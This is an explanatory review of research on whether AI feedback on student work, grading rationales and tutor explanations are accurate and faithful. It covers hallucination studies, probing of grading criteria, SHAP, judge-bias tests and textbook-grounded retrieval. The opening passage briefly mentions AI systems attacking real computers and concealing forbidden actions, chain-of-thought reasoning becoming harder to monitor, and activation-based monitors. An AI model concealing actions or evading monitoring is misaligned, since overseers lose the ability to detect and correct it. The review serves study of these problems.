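Developers have begun to use such tools for practical work before they fully understand how their models operate. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward solving immediate safety problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly pursued a complete account of how models work, and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

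One reason to examine a model's internal activity is that its written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that developers increasingly have to investigate harmful behavior after it happens, including attacks by AI systems on real computers and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what influenced the model when it acted, and the model's own account may leave that out.

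Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the NLA descriptions suggested that it had treated the user as a foreign speaker. This helped researchers find the cause, which was training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

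Tools that translate activations into text are now also the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in everyday use. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

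## Does AI feedback match the work the student handed in?

A feedback comment can misstate the student's work or the marking scheme, and checking it against one can miss an error about the other. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) trained several small models to rate comments on essays. One of them checks whether a comment follows from the rubric's description of the score the essay received, but it isn't given the essay. If a rubric describes a 6 as "no control group", this check would accept the comment about the cress report.

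*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors in feedback by whether the comment conflicts with its input, with itself or with known facts. The input includes both the assignment description and the student's submission, so a count of conflicts with the input doesn't show which one the model misread. A teacher might fix misreadings of the assignment by rewriting the instructions, but that probably wouldn't help with misreadings of the student's work.

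### Feedback on project reports

In *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments*, Jia, Cui and colleagues (2024) counted hallucinations in AI feedback on reports from a graduate software course. They compared BART, a small language model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on 434 reports and the instructor's comments, with GPT-4, which received five examples in its prompt. Two annotators checked each sentence of the feedback on 50 other reports.

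| System | Intrinsic hallucinations | Extrinsic hallucinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART | 16.0% | 11.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8% | 13.7% | 23.5% |

GPT-4 advised one student to add a table of contents, which the report already had. Another comment criticized the size of the screenshots, although the system had received only text. Some extrinsic hallucinations were true. For example, one comment recommended a larger font for the code, and the font was small, but the input did not include the font size.

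Jia and colleagues suspect that BART learned misleading patterns from the instructor's comments and that GPT-4 knew too little about the course. If an instructor often complains that test plans are missing, a model trained on those comments may repeat the complaint to a student who included one.

The figure for GPT-4 may understate the problem, because the model tended to begin by summarizing the student's report. These summaries were accurate but gave students no new information. For example, if two of eight critical sentences are hallucinated, the rate is 25 percent. Adding two accurate summary sentences lowers it to 20 percent without improving the criticism.

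The researchers also tested automatic detectors on 1,430 labeled sentences of BART's feedback. The best was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, with an F1 of about 72 percent. This doesn't mean that it was right 72 percent of the time. F1 combines *precision* (*P*), the share of flagged sentences that really are hallucinated, with *recall* (*R*), the share of hallucinated sentences that the detector flags:

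$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The 72 percent is an average of two such scores, 86.9 for recognizing sound sentences and only 57.2 for recognizing hallucinated ones. About 29 percent of the sentences were hallucinated. At that rate, a detector checking 1,000 sentences would get both scores if it caught 134 of the 290 hallucinated ones and wrongly flagged 45 of the 710 sound ones. Its precision would be 75 percent, but with a recall of 46 percent it would miss more than half of the hallucinations. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but a newer detector's average could hide the same weakness.

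### When the model has the correct answers

A model can give wrong feedback even when it receives the correct answers. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, studied a mock statistics exam that 70 students at LMU Munich took in January 2024. For each of 38 tasks, GPT-4 received the question, the student's answer, the scoring guidelines and the correct solution, and wrote a comment.

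One of the researchers, who grades the real exam, read all 2,389 comments, and a colleague checked the flagged ones. They found errors in 167 comments (7.0 percent), or about 2.4 faulty comments per student.

Two tasks accounted for 64 of the 167 errors, and thirteen tasks had none. In one of the two, the question relied on a new table, but GPT-4 used an earlier one in 34 comments. In the other, a variable recorded only whether a household had children, but in 30 comments GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. A teacher could have found the table error by reading a few comments on that task. Because 34 of about 70 comments were wrong, a random five would include at least one wrong comment about 97 percent of the time.

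Other errors came from the way GPT-4 used the solutions. Students had to interpret a result showing that households spend 0.3021 euros more on vacations for each additional euro of income. Ten students gave that figure, and GPT-4 told them they were wrong because the solution had "30 cents". In 14 comments on another task, it showed the formula from the solution but explained a different calculation method.

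A student can easily spot some of these mistakes. Most would realize that 0.30 euros and 30 cents are the same amount, or notice when a comment on a question about cats and dogs mentions birds and fish. Herklotz and colleagues worry more about convincing but wrong explanations of statistical concepts, such as comments that confused ordered categories with unordered ones. In a survey, 93 percent of respondents rated the feedback as useful, but these ratings can't rule out such errors, because a beginner who believes a wrong explanation may also find it useful.

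### Comments on handwritten exams

AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, tested a newer model on handwritten answers. Claude Opus 4.6 graded a midterm exam in computer graphics with a detailed marking scheme. The students, at a Saudi university, wrote in a mixture of Arabic and English. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, then checked the model's comments on 20 items in each of 20 papers.

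When a student lost marks, a comment counted as accurate if it identified what went wrong and explained it correctly. Claude's comments did so for 205 of 221 items (92.8 percent). When a student got full marks, the comment had to describe correctly why the answer was right, and 175 of 179 did (97.8 percent). One drawing question accounted for 12 of the 20 faulty comments. Without it, the rates would have been 96.2 and 100 percent.

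AlGhamdi describes three recurring failures in the grading and feedback:

- **Rewarding keywords.** One question asked how the shades of gray in an image determine the look of a material. Claude gave credit for answers that used words such as "smooth" and "rough" without explaining the connection.
- **Misreading corrections.** A student circled the right option, crossed it out and circled a wrong one. Claude gave the mark for the crossed-out choice, although it had read a similar correction properly elsewhere in the same paper.
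- **Relying on notes beside a drawing.** A student joined two points that should have stayed separate and wrote "not stripes" next to the drawing. Claude gave full marks, apparently because of the note.

Rewarding keywords is a mistake about what the marking scheme requires, so a more explicit scheme might prevent it. It would do less to prevent misreadings of the submission itself, such as a crossed-out choice or a drawing, since Claude handled similar corrections inconsistently under the same rules.

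AlGhamdi alone graded the papers and judged the comments, and another teacher might have accepted more or fewer comments. The figures are also based on grades that AlGhamdi revised after comparing them with Claude's.

In both exams, errors were more common in comments on flawed work. GPT-4's comments contained errors for about 11 percent of incorrect statistics answers and 2.6 percent of correct ones. For Claude, the rates were 7.2 percent when the student had lost marks and 2.2 percent otherwise. Students who do badly therefore receive more faulty comments, even though they most need good ones and may be the least able to spot a mistake.

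### Accurate comments that miss the misunderstanding

Suppose a student writes, "Tray B is the control because I controlled how much water it got." A model might comment, "You could say more about your control group." This is accurate, but it doesn't address the student's misunderstanding of what a control group is. A teacher would more likely explain that the control group is the one that doesn't get the treatment.

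In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) looked for this difference in comments on 3,041 answers to 50 computer science questions at a Spanish university. The course's instructor and three inexpensive models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Google had each commented on every answer. Each model received the question, the student's answer and an ideal answer. A program searched each comment for typical wording, such as "confus" or "incorrect" for a misconception and "should" for a suggestion.

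| Content of the comment | Instructor | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 63.7% | 78.1–87.1% |
| Something missing from the answer | 77.7% | 60.3–88.5% |
| A misconception | 15.0% | 4.8–7.4% |
| A suggestion for improvement | 15.8% | 74.6–92.0% |

The gap was widest for the weakest answers. For answers the instructor scored 0 to 2 out of 10, 31.5 percent of the instructor's comments pointed out a misconception, compared with 5 to 7 percent of the models'. The models also praised about half of these answers, while the instructor praised 22.6 percent.

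Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' feedback works mainly as a checklist of what the student's answer covers. Comparing that answer with the ideal one may contribute to this, because the comparison shows which points are missing more easily than it shows what the student believes.

Like the word searches used in hint tests, this one can miss paraphrases, and it doesn't show whether the student had a misconception. The instructor's comments were also much longer, averaging 59 words compared with 23 to 28 for the models, so they had more room for a diagnosis. Length can't explain the whole pattern, though, since the models fitted far more suggestions into their shorter comments. Other models might do better, and so might these three if they were told to look for misconceptions, but the experiment didn't test either possibility.

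### Why these rates don't show a trend

The error rates in the table below range from 23.5 percent to 5 percent, but they don't by themselves show that feedback has improved. The two highest rates both come from GPT-4, so a better model can't be the main reason for the difference between those two.

| Student work | Model | Unit counted | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
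| Project reports | GPT-4 with examples | Sentence | Anything the report contradicts or doesn't support | 23.5% |
| Statistics exam | GPT-4 with solutions | Whole comment | Anything wrong or likely to confuse a beginner | 7.0% |
| Computer graphics exam | Claude Opus 4.6 with a marking scheme | Whole comment | A wrong or partly wrong explanation | 5.0% |

The most obvious difference is in the tasks. A statistics question has a short answer and a known solution, but a 700-word project report can have many strengths and weaknesses, with no solution to list them.

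The hallucination rate also depends on whether it is counted per sentence or per comment, because longer texts have more chances to contain an error. If hallucinations occur independently, a rate of 23.5 percent per sentence would mean that about 66 percent of four-sentence comments contain at least one.

The definitions also differ. The true remark about the small font counts as a hallucination in the first row but wouldn't count as an error in the other two. In the statistics exam, the researchers flagged some explanations that were merely incomplete for a first-year student.

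The error rate also depends on how many of the students' answers are correct. If 80 percent of the statistics answers had been correct instead of 48 percent, and the error rates for correct and incorrect answers had stayed the same, errors would have fallen from 7.0 to about 4.3 percent of comments. A study of progress would have to give old and new models the same student work and have the same people judge the comments by the same rules.

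These rates should be compared with teachers' own, because teachers make mistakes too. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that human markers occasionally gave a blank answer full marks by clicking the wrong box. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), judges accepted only 88 percent of human-written comments as accurate and helpful. But some of the rejected comments were legitimate, such as "comma after to" or a comment on a contradiction visible only in the full essay, not in the excerpt. So a perfect score on such a test may be impossible for any writer.

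Direct comparisons between models and teachers have produced conflicting results. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an experiment by Wan and Chen in which four student researchers rated 16 pairs of comments on a physics question. They found GPT-3.5's comments as correct as the human ones and more helpful. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) cites an experiment on academic writing in which students rejected more than 40 percent of the AI comments and less than 20 percent of the instructors', without knowing who had written them. A student can reject a correct comment, so these figures measure acceptance rather than accuracy.

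### Comments that would fit any essay

Feedback such as "You explain your experiment clearly, but your method could use more detail" would suit almost any lab report, since most are clear in places and could use more detail somewhere. It would probably pass a source check, but the reader would learn very little from it, as with the vague answer about wind energy that FACTS Grounding counts as a failure.

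Chu and colleagues measure how specific a comment is by looking for essay passages that it quotes. They calculate the share of the comment's sentences that refer to the essay and the share of the essay's sentences that the comment refers to, then combine the two in an F1 score. If two of a comment's five sentences refer to the cress report, and together they quote 8 of its 40 sentences, the shares are 0.4 and 0.2 and the score is 0.27, whereas the generic comment above would score zero.

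This measure also has gaps. The comment "Your report has no control group" makes a definite claim about the report, but it would also score zero because it quotes nothing. A comment that quoted every sentence and misinterpreted them all would get a perfect score. But the formula served only to label training data. When three education experts chose the more specific of two comments, the best small model trained on such data agreed with them 83 percent of the time, compared with at most 75 percent for GPT-5.1.

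Another approach is to test whether someone can match a comment to the work it describes. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* tried this with 442 handwritten answers to one trigonometry question. Gemini 3.8 Flash was given an answer and five comments, one written for that answer and four for other students' answers, and ranked the comments by how well they fit. It put the right comment first 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Most of its mistakes involved nearly identical solutions, which deserve similar comments.

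The comments were clearly not generic, but they could still have been wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash both wrote the comments and matched them to students, so if it misread a minus sign the same way both times, it would match a mistaken comment to the right student. A teacher who tries this test should have a person do the matching, or at least a different model.

Feedback can also be specific without being much use. For *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) collected 2,988 short essays by 283 Estonian students, along with a chatbot's feedback on each essay and the student's reaction to it. GPT-5.4 rated 99 percent of the feedback 4 or 5 out of 5 for how closely it engaged with the essay. It classified only 57 percent of the students' reactions as saying the feedback was helpful, with 34 percent mixed and 9 percent negative.

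After the fourth assignment, the course changed the prompt to ask for more concrete comments. Fewer students then complained about generic or repetitive feedback, but more specific comments were not enough to make students find the feedback useful. Some said that the chatbot had misread their essay or misunderstood the task, and 19 percent of reactions to the twelfth of the 13 assignments included this complaint. Karjus and colleagues did not check whether those students were right. A detector classified 40 percent of the essays as wholly or partly AI-generated, so some students may have been reacting to comments on work they hadn't written.

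## Do the reasons given for a grade explain the grade?

Even feedback that describes a student's work correctly may not give the real reason for the mark. A grading tool can also agree closely with human graders without applying the rubric as they do, although developers often cite such agreement to defend their tools.

### Agreement with human graders

Duolingo (2025), which offers an online English test for university applicants, reports a correlation of 0.85 between its automatic writing scores and human ratings, and 0.87 between the ratings of two humans. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) The company takes the similarity of these figures as evidence that its automatic scores depend on the same aspects of language as the human ratings, weighted in the same way.

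A high correlation between a model's marks and a teacher's doesn't show that they use the same criteria. If a teacher marked lab reports only on the quality of the method and a model marked them only on length, their marks could still correlate highly, because students who run careful experiments usually have more to write about. Duolingo's system measures much more than length, but the correlation doesn't show this.

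*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compares graders' reasons as well as their scores. Seven models scored 30 emails that American college students had written in Chinese. GPT-4o agreed with two certified raters at 0.86 and 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The raters agreed with each other at 0.87. The researchers then measured how similar the wording of each model's reasons was to that of one rater's. For most models, the reasons were slightly less similar when the scores matched than when they differed. The opposite would be expected if matching scores came from matching reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasons had a similarity of 0.57 to the rater's when the scores matched and 0.62 when they were a point apart. The sample is too small for that difference to mean much, and the models are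 old, but the results give no sign that agreement on scores came with agreement on reasons.

*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), written for the English exam regulator Ofqual, notes that, according to both research and industry guidance, agreement with human marks is not enough to show that marks are valid. Designers of older scoring programs chose which features counted, so experts could see whether those features were relevant. With a language model, someone has to investigate which features affect the marks.

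### Several criteria, one overall score

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) studied 25 *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models scored 75 short answers, emails and essays from BESTEP, an English exam for college students in Taiwan. Human raters had given each response an overall score. The exam's six criteria are grammar, vocabulary, spelling and punctuation, cohesion (how well sentences connect), relevance to the task and relevance of the argument.

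The researchers first trained probes to predict the human score from a model's activations just before it wrote its own score. At the best layer, the probes accounted for an average of 77 percent of the variation in human scores for essays, 63 percent for emails and 43 percent for short answers. They clearly beat chance in all 25 models for essays but in only 9 for short answers. Most of the models therefore had information about how good a longer response was. Probes at the last layer were typically about a third less accurate than those at the best layer, so the models may not have used all of this information.

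Next, Huang and colleagues looked for the separate criteria. They had another model make 26 good responses worse on one criterion at a time. To worsen the grammar, for instance, it changed "Three tours will be given" to "Three tour will be give". Two trained graders identified the intended criterion in all 104 altered responses. For each criterion, the difference between the average activations for the original and altered responses gave a *direction*.

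In emails and essays, the directions for the grading criteria were partly separate. Grammar and vocabulary had a similarity of 0.49, and grammar and relevance of the argument had −0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In short answers, the researchers couldn't distinguish the grammar direction from the one for spelling and punctuation.

They then steered the models by adding one of these directions while a model scored an altered response. The outcome was the model's expected score,

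$$E = \sum_k k\,p_k$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to score *k*. A model that gives a 3 with a probability of 60 percent and a 4 with a probability of 40 percent has an expected score of 3.4.

Huang and colleagues found that the grammar direction helped a response with bad grammar about as much as the vocabulary direction did. They reasoned that the grammar direction should have helped more if the model controlled the criteria separately. Over all the comparisons, the matching direction raised the score by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, less than 2 percent of the effect. Among the quarter of directions they measured most reliably, matching ones raised the score by 0.67 points and mismatched ones by 0.61. The direction for spelling and punctuation was the strongest, and the one for relevance of the argument had no detectable effect.

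This result alone doesn't rule out separate judgments, because the researchers measured only the overall score. A grader that marked grammar and vocabulary separately and added the two marks would also give a higher total if either mark went up. Another of their tests gives stronger evidence: when they removed the part that all the criteria's directions had in common, what was left no longer raised the score. The models' scores seem to have depended mostly on something the criteria share, perhaps a general impression of quality. If a grader works this way, the comment "I took marks off for grammar" can be right about the student's grammar and still misdescribe how the grader reached the score.

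Human raters have a similar weakness, the *halo effect*, in which their overall impression of a piece of work affects their marks for separate criteria. A teacher who admires a neatly written cress report may be generous about its method too. The models may have reproduced this pattern, or they may have merged criteria that human raters keep apart. Huang and colleagues couldn't tell which, because their 75 responses had no human scores for individual criteria. If the halo effect does influence human marks, a model could match those marks closely by showing the same bias.

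Graders in actual use may behave differently. The 25 models were base models with at most about 10 billion weights, while schools and testing companies typically use models trained further to follow instructions or to score. The base models also graded poorly. Their scores had a median correlation of 0.41 with human scores, and none reached 0.8. A model that can barely grade may have no separate criteria to apply. The seven best graders showed the same pattern as the rest, which weakens this objection, but even their correlations were below Duolingo's 0.85.

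The models also had to give an overall score straight away. A grader that first writes a mark for each criterion might base its total on those marks. A tester could check this by editing one mark and seeing whether the total changes.

### Removing the sentences behind a rating

A teacher can delete a sentence and ask a model for a new mark, but usually can't change the model's activations. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) tested models by deleting sentences from transcripts of elementary math lessons. Expert observers had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in each 15-minute segment from 1 to 7. Two kinds of model then rated 1,230 segments: small language models trained on the observers' ratings, and general-purpose models, mostly much larger, that received only instructions and examples.

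The researchers asked each general-purpose model to list the ten sentences that mattered most. For the small models, they found the important sentences with SHAP, a method that borrows an idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the sentences are the players and the rating is the winnings. A sentence's share is the average change it makes to the rating when someone adds the sentences one by one, taken over every possible order. For *n* sentences,

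$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where *S* runs over all sets of sentences that don't include sentence *i*, |*S*| is the number of sentences in the set, and *f* is the rating.

Suppose a model's mark for the method in the cress report depends on two sentences.

| Sentences included | Mark |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| "Tray B, the control tray, had only water" | 4 |
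| "Both trays got the same light" | 3 |
| Both | 6 |

The control sentence adds 2 marks if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is 2.5. The light sentence adds 1 or 2, so its share is 1.5. The shares add up to 4, the difference between the full mark and the mark with neither sentence. A transcript of 100 sentences has more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible combinations, so programs estimate the shares from a sample of them.

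Bueno and colleagues removed the chosen sentences one at a time and had the same model rate the segment again. For six of the models, they also removed random sentences of similar length. The table shows the average fall in the rating after ten removals, calculated from the averages they report. A negative number means the rating rose.

| Model | How the sentences were chosen | Fall after removing them | Fall after removing random sentences |
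|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model's own list | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model's own list | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | The model's own list | 0.03 | 0.02 |

They conclude that SHAP is more faithful than the models' own choices, but the table only partly supports this. Mistral Small's list did little better than random sentences, while Qwen3 235B's list produced the largest fall. The researchers also used SHAP only on the small models and asked only the general-purpose ones for lists, so any difference between the methods could be due to the models. The same problem affects their finding that the two methods typically shared only one or two of their ten sentences. Better evidence for SHAP is that removing the sentence it ranked first for a small model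 often shifted a general-purpose model's rating, although SHAP had never been applied to that model.

The averages could hide some influences, because a fall in one segment's rating cancels out a rise in another's. The ratings were also poor, and finding the sentences that drive them doesn't improve them. The best small model was off by 0.96 points on average, the same as always guessing the middle rating, and the general-purpose models did worse.

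Deleting text can test only reasons that refer to something in the text. A teacher can delete the sentence about the control tray, but to test the reason "You measured each tray only once", the teacher has to add measurements the student never made.

### Reasons that change with the verdict

When an irrelevant cue changes a model's verdict, the model's reasons can change to match. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small judge models choose the better of two summaries and explain why. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither was much better than the other. The researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older kind of program. They first showed the labels the wrong way round, then corrected them. The summaries stayed the same, but the judges changed their verdicts 76 to 85 percent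 of the time.

Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped, with reversal rates of 76 to 82 percent. Reversals fell to between 5 and 22 percent when a judge had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations, before expressing any preference. The judge couldn't change these notes afterward and had to base its scores and verdict on them. Judges using this method also called most unlabeled pairs ties, which may have left them with less to reverse. But judges given only the four criteria called most pairs ties too, and still often reversed their verdicts.

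Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text. This shifted 4 to 11 percent of verdicts toward that summary when the judges had no special instructions, and 9 to 14 percent when they had the four criteria. With fixed notes, the shift was at most 2 percent. The explanations of judges with the four criteria were the most likely to echo the padding, for example by treating extra length as useful detail. A model can therefore use a rubric's terms to justify a preference unrelated to the rubric.

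These judges were small models comparing summaries, and the researchers report no margins of error, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. The drop in reversals is too large to dismiss for that reason. It suggests that a grading model should quote its evidence on the method before it gives a mark or sees a remark such as "I'd expect about a 6". The quotes could still be selective, but the teacher would at least know what the mark was supposed to be based on.

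### Building the reasons into the score

Another approach is to calculate the score from the reasons. According to Huang and colleagues, a 2026 report on the Duolingo English Test argues that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability". The test instead divides writing into four parts, and a feature from a language model can affect the score through only one of them.

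| Part of the writing score | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|
| Content | How similar the response is in meaning to the question |
| Coherence | A rating from 0 to 6 by a language model trained on experts' ratings |
| Vocabulary | The share of words at an advanced level |
| Grammar | How deeply the phrases in each sentence are nested |

Suppose a simplified version of this system scores each of four parts from 0 to 6 and takes the average. If the language model overrates a response's coherence by 2 points, the overall score rises by only half a point, and a reviewer can trace that half point to the coherence score. A statement such as "Your vocabulary score lowered your overall score" is faithful because the overall score is calculated from the part scores.

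The design doesn't explain why the language model gave a particular rating for coherence. An influence such as length could also affect several ratings at once. If a longer response seemed both more relevant and more coherent, the breakdown would present the effect of length as two separate strengths.

### Contributions that must add up

In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) trained a model to explain its estimates in numbers. The model estimates how much advanced math courses would raise a high school student's chance of enrolling in a four-year college, rather than grading work.

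Pan and colleagues began with a statistical model fitted to the records of American students. They split each of its estimates into a baseline, contributions from the student's characteristics, and a *residual* for whatever those contributions didn't explain. They used a language model to turn these figures into written explanations, then trained a smaller one, a version of Gemma 4 that can run on a laptop, to produce both the estimate and the explanation from a student's record. The figures for one student in the training data were as follows.

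| Item | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Baseline (average effect for all students) | +22.9 |
| Attends a private school | −4.6 |
| Above-average math achievement | −4.1 |
| Below-average family income and status | +3.8 |
| Expects to finish a bachelor's degree | +3.1 |
| Combined effect of math achievement and school climate | −1.6 |
| Residual | +2.0 |
| Estimated effect | +21.5 |

Pan and colleagues chose this method over SHAP partly because SHAP's shares have to add up exactly, so they never show that part of an estimate is unexplained.

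Their audit of the small model has four layers:

- The contributions must add up to the estimate, and every number in the explanation must come from them.
- The factors that the explanation cites must be the influential ones.
- The recommendation must match the one that the true effect supports or, when nobody knows the true effect, the statistical model's.
- The model must not recommend the courses to students whom they would harm.

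For 1,834 students whose records the researchers had kept out of training, 98.8 percent of the explanations passed the check on numbers and wording. The small model named the same leading factor as the statistical model for 81 percent of the students. But it recommended the courses to all 34 students for whom the statistical model recommended against them. Because there were so few of these students, the two models' recommendations still matched 98.1 percent of the time, the same rate as if the small model had recommended the courses to every student.

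The researchers also ran simulations in which they knew the true effects. In one simulation where harm was rare, the small model recommended the treatment to every student whom the treatment would harm, yet 99.8 percent of its explanations passed the check on numbers. Most of these errors came from the statistical model, and the small model repeated them in fluent, consistent prose.

The listed contributions can also add up to the estimate even if those factors didn't produce it. A model could settle on 21.5 first and then list plausible contributions, since a suitable residual makes any list add up. A tester could check for unusually large residuals or change one characteristic in the record and see whether the estimate moves as the explanation implies.

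### What a checkable score can cost

An ordinary program could calculate the mark from a language model's answers. For the cress report, the model might answer questions such as "Does the report describe a control group?" and "Did the student repeat the measurements?", quoting the report wherever possible. The program would start at 10 and subtract the rubric's deduction for each "no". If the model overlooked the control tray, the student would see the deduction and could point to the tray. The report's length could affect the mark only by changing the model's answers. The stated deductions would therefore explain the mark, even if nobody knew why the model had answered "no".

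Splitting a grading task into separate criteria may make the grade less accurate. RAND, an American research organization, compared several ways of grading with language models and found that separate criteria consistently did worse than a single rubric. A fixed list of questions also can't reward a clever experiment that the list's author didn't foresee.

Automation may also narrow what a test measures. In *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, Cushing (2025) argues that Duolingo's commitment to automatic question writing and scoring limits how fully its test can represent academic language. ETS, which published the paper, owns the competing TOEFL test and so has an interest in this conclusion. The concern is still reasonable, because a program can measure how deeply a sentence's phrases are nested much more easily than it can judge whether the sentence makes a good point.

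These drawbacks are probably smaller for the method section of a lab report, which has a few definite requirements, than for an essay, whose quality depends largely on how the parts work together. A student who wants to appeal may also be better off with a slightly less accurate mark whose mistakes are easy to find.

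## Can a tutor's explanations be kept to the textbook or to a valid proof?

An AI tutor can give a correct explanation that doesn't fit the course, for example by using a definition the student hasn't learned. Many tutors therefore search the textbook before answering. In mathematics, a program can also check whether each step of a proof is valid.

### How a tutor finds the right pages

To prepare a textbook for retrieval-augmented generation, a program cuts it into short, overlapping chunks. An *embedding model* then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that texts with similar content get similar lists. When a student asks a question, the program makes an embedding of the question too and looks for the chunks whose embeddings are most similar to it. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is

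$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where the double bars denote the length of a list, treated as an arrow in space. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Identical lists score 1.

The program then puts the best chunks into the prompt and tells the model to answer from them. Many tutors also cite the course materials so that students can look up the source, as *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026) describes. But retrieval controls only what the model receives. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a campus tutor and points out that an answer can include a valid link to a textbook passage and still misread the conditions in it.

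A good explanation also needs background that the question doesn't mention. If the student with the cress report asks why an experiment needs a control group, the search will probably find the textbook's definition, but the student may need to know what a "treatment" is and why two trays of cress might differ even without fertilizer. The program hasn't searched for those points, so the model fills them in from its training.

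In *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026) connect this problem to a theory by the philosopher Peter Achinstein. They take it to mean that explaining something involves answering both the question asked and the unasked questions a listener needs answered to understand.

### Three programming textbooks

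Sovrano and Bacchelli tested how closely tutors followed textbooks on Java, Python and Pharo, a less common programming language. For each book, they took 30 of the most viewed questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. They had six models, all now old, answer with and without retrieval. With retrieval, they prompted the model to combine the most relevant chunks and give a page reference for every statement.

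Adherence was the share of an answer's clauses that closely matched a clause in the book, measured with a variant of FActScore. Without retrieval, the median was 0 percent, although the answers were generally correct. With retrieval, the median ranged from 22 percent for GPT-4o to 40 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models often added material from memory, especially in examples. When asked about reading files in Pharo, GPT-4o recommended UTF8TextConverter, which is not in the Pharo book.

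To reduce such additions, the researchers also retrieved passages for questions that the student hadn't asked. They had a model read every paragraph of each book and write questions that the paragraph answers, which produced 40,737 questions for the Java book alone. When a student asks something, the program finds 25 similar questions among these and adds some simple ones of the form "What is X?" It discards questions without a supporting passage, then gives the model the five with the best-matching passages, along with those passages.

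One student question was "What is dependency injection?" In dependency injection, a piece of code is given the components it needs instead of creating them itself. One of the program's five extra questions, "What is dependency in the context of classes?", is useful background. The other four, including "What is the Dependency Inversion Principle?", are all about that principle. None is about why a programmer would supply a component from outside, although Sovrano and Bacchelli say elsewhere that a good explanation should cover this. The method chooses questions that the book answers well, which may not be the ones the student needs answered.

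Adherence rose clearly for four of the models.

| Model | Retrieval for the student's question | Retrieval for implied questions too |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.0% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 33.3% | 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 35.4% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 63%" is a relative figure for Llama 3 8B, whose median rose by 21 percentage points. Gains for Mixtral were weak. The figures for GPT-4o are inconsistent, since the paper gives medians of 22.2 and 33.3 percent but an improvement of 8.1 percent, which was not statistically significant.

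Following the passages closely can also lead to wrong answers when the search fails. The Pharo book mentions a command called "yourself" only briefly, and the search missed it. Smaller models then wrongly answered that the command didn't exist, while larger ones usually avoided the mistake by relying on memory.

Sovrano and Bacchelli also tested whether people liked the more adherent explanations less. They recruited 220 people with programming experience and excluded those who rushed or gave every explanation the top score, which left 165. Each participant saw six questions, each with three explanations: one without retrieval, one with ordinary retrieval and one with the added questions. Participants rated satisfaction, relevance and correctness from 0 to 10, with an accepted Stack Overflow answer for comparison.

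Ratings for the new method were not significantly lower than for ordinary retrieval, and neither method scored significantly higher than the same model without retrieval. The participants had no textbook, and the researchers had removed the page references, so the ratings can't show whether anyone noticed a departure from the book. The participants also already knew how to program, and beginners might have reacted differently.

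### What the adherence score counts

The score measures whether clauses have similar embeddings, not whether one entails the other. A clause counts as adherent if its similarity to some clause in the textbook is above 0.7. However, a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its embedding. Sovrano and Bacchelli reason that the subject, verb and object are each worth a third of a clause, so a score above two-thirds requires all three to match, but embeddings don't divide meaning into equal thirds.

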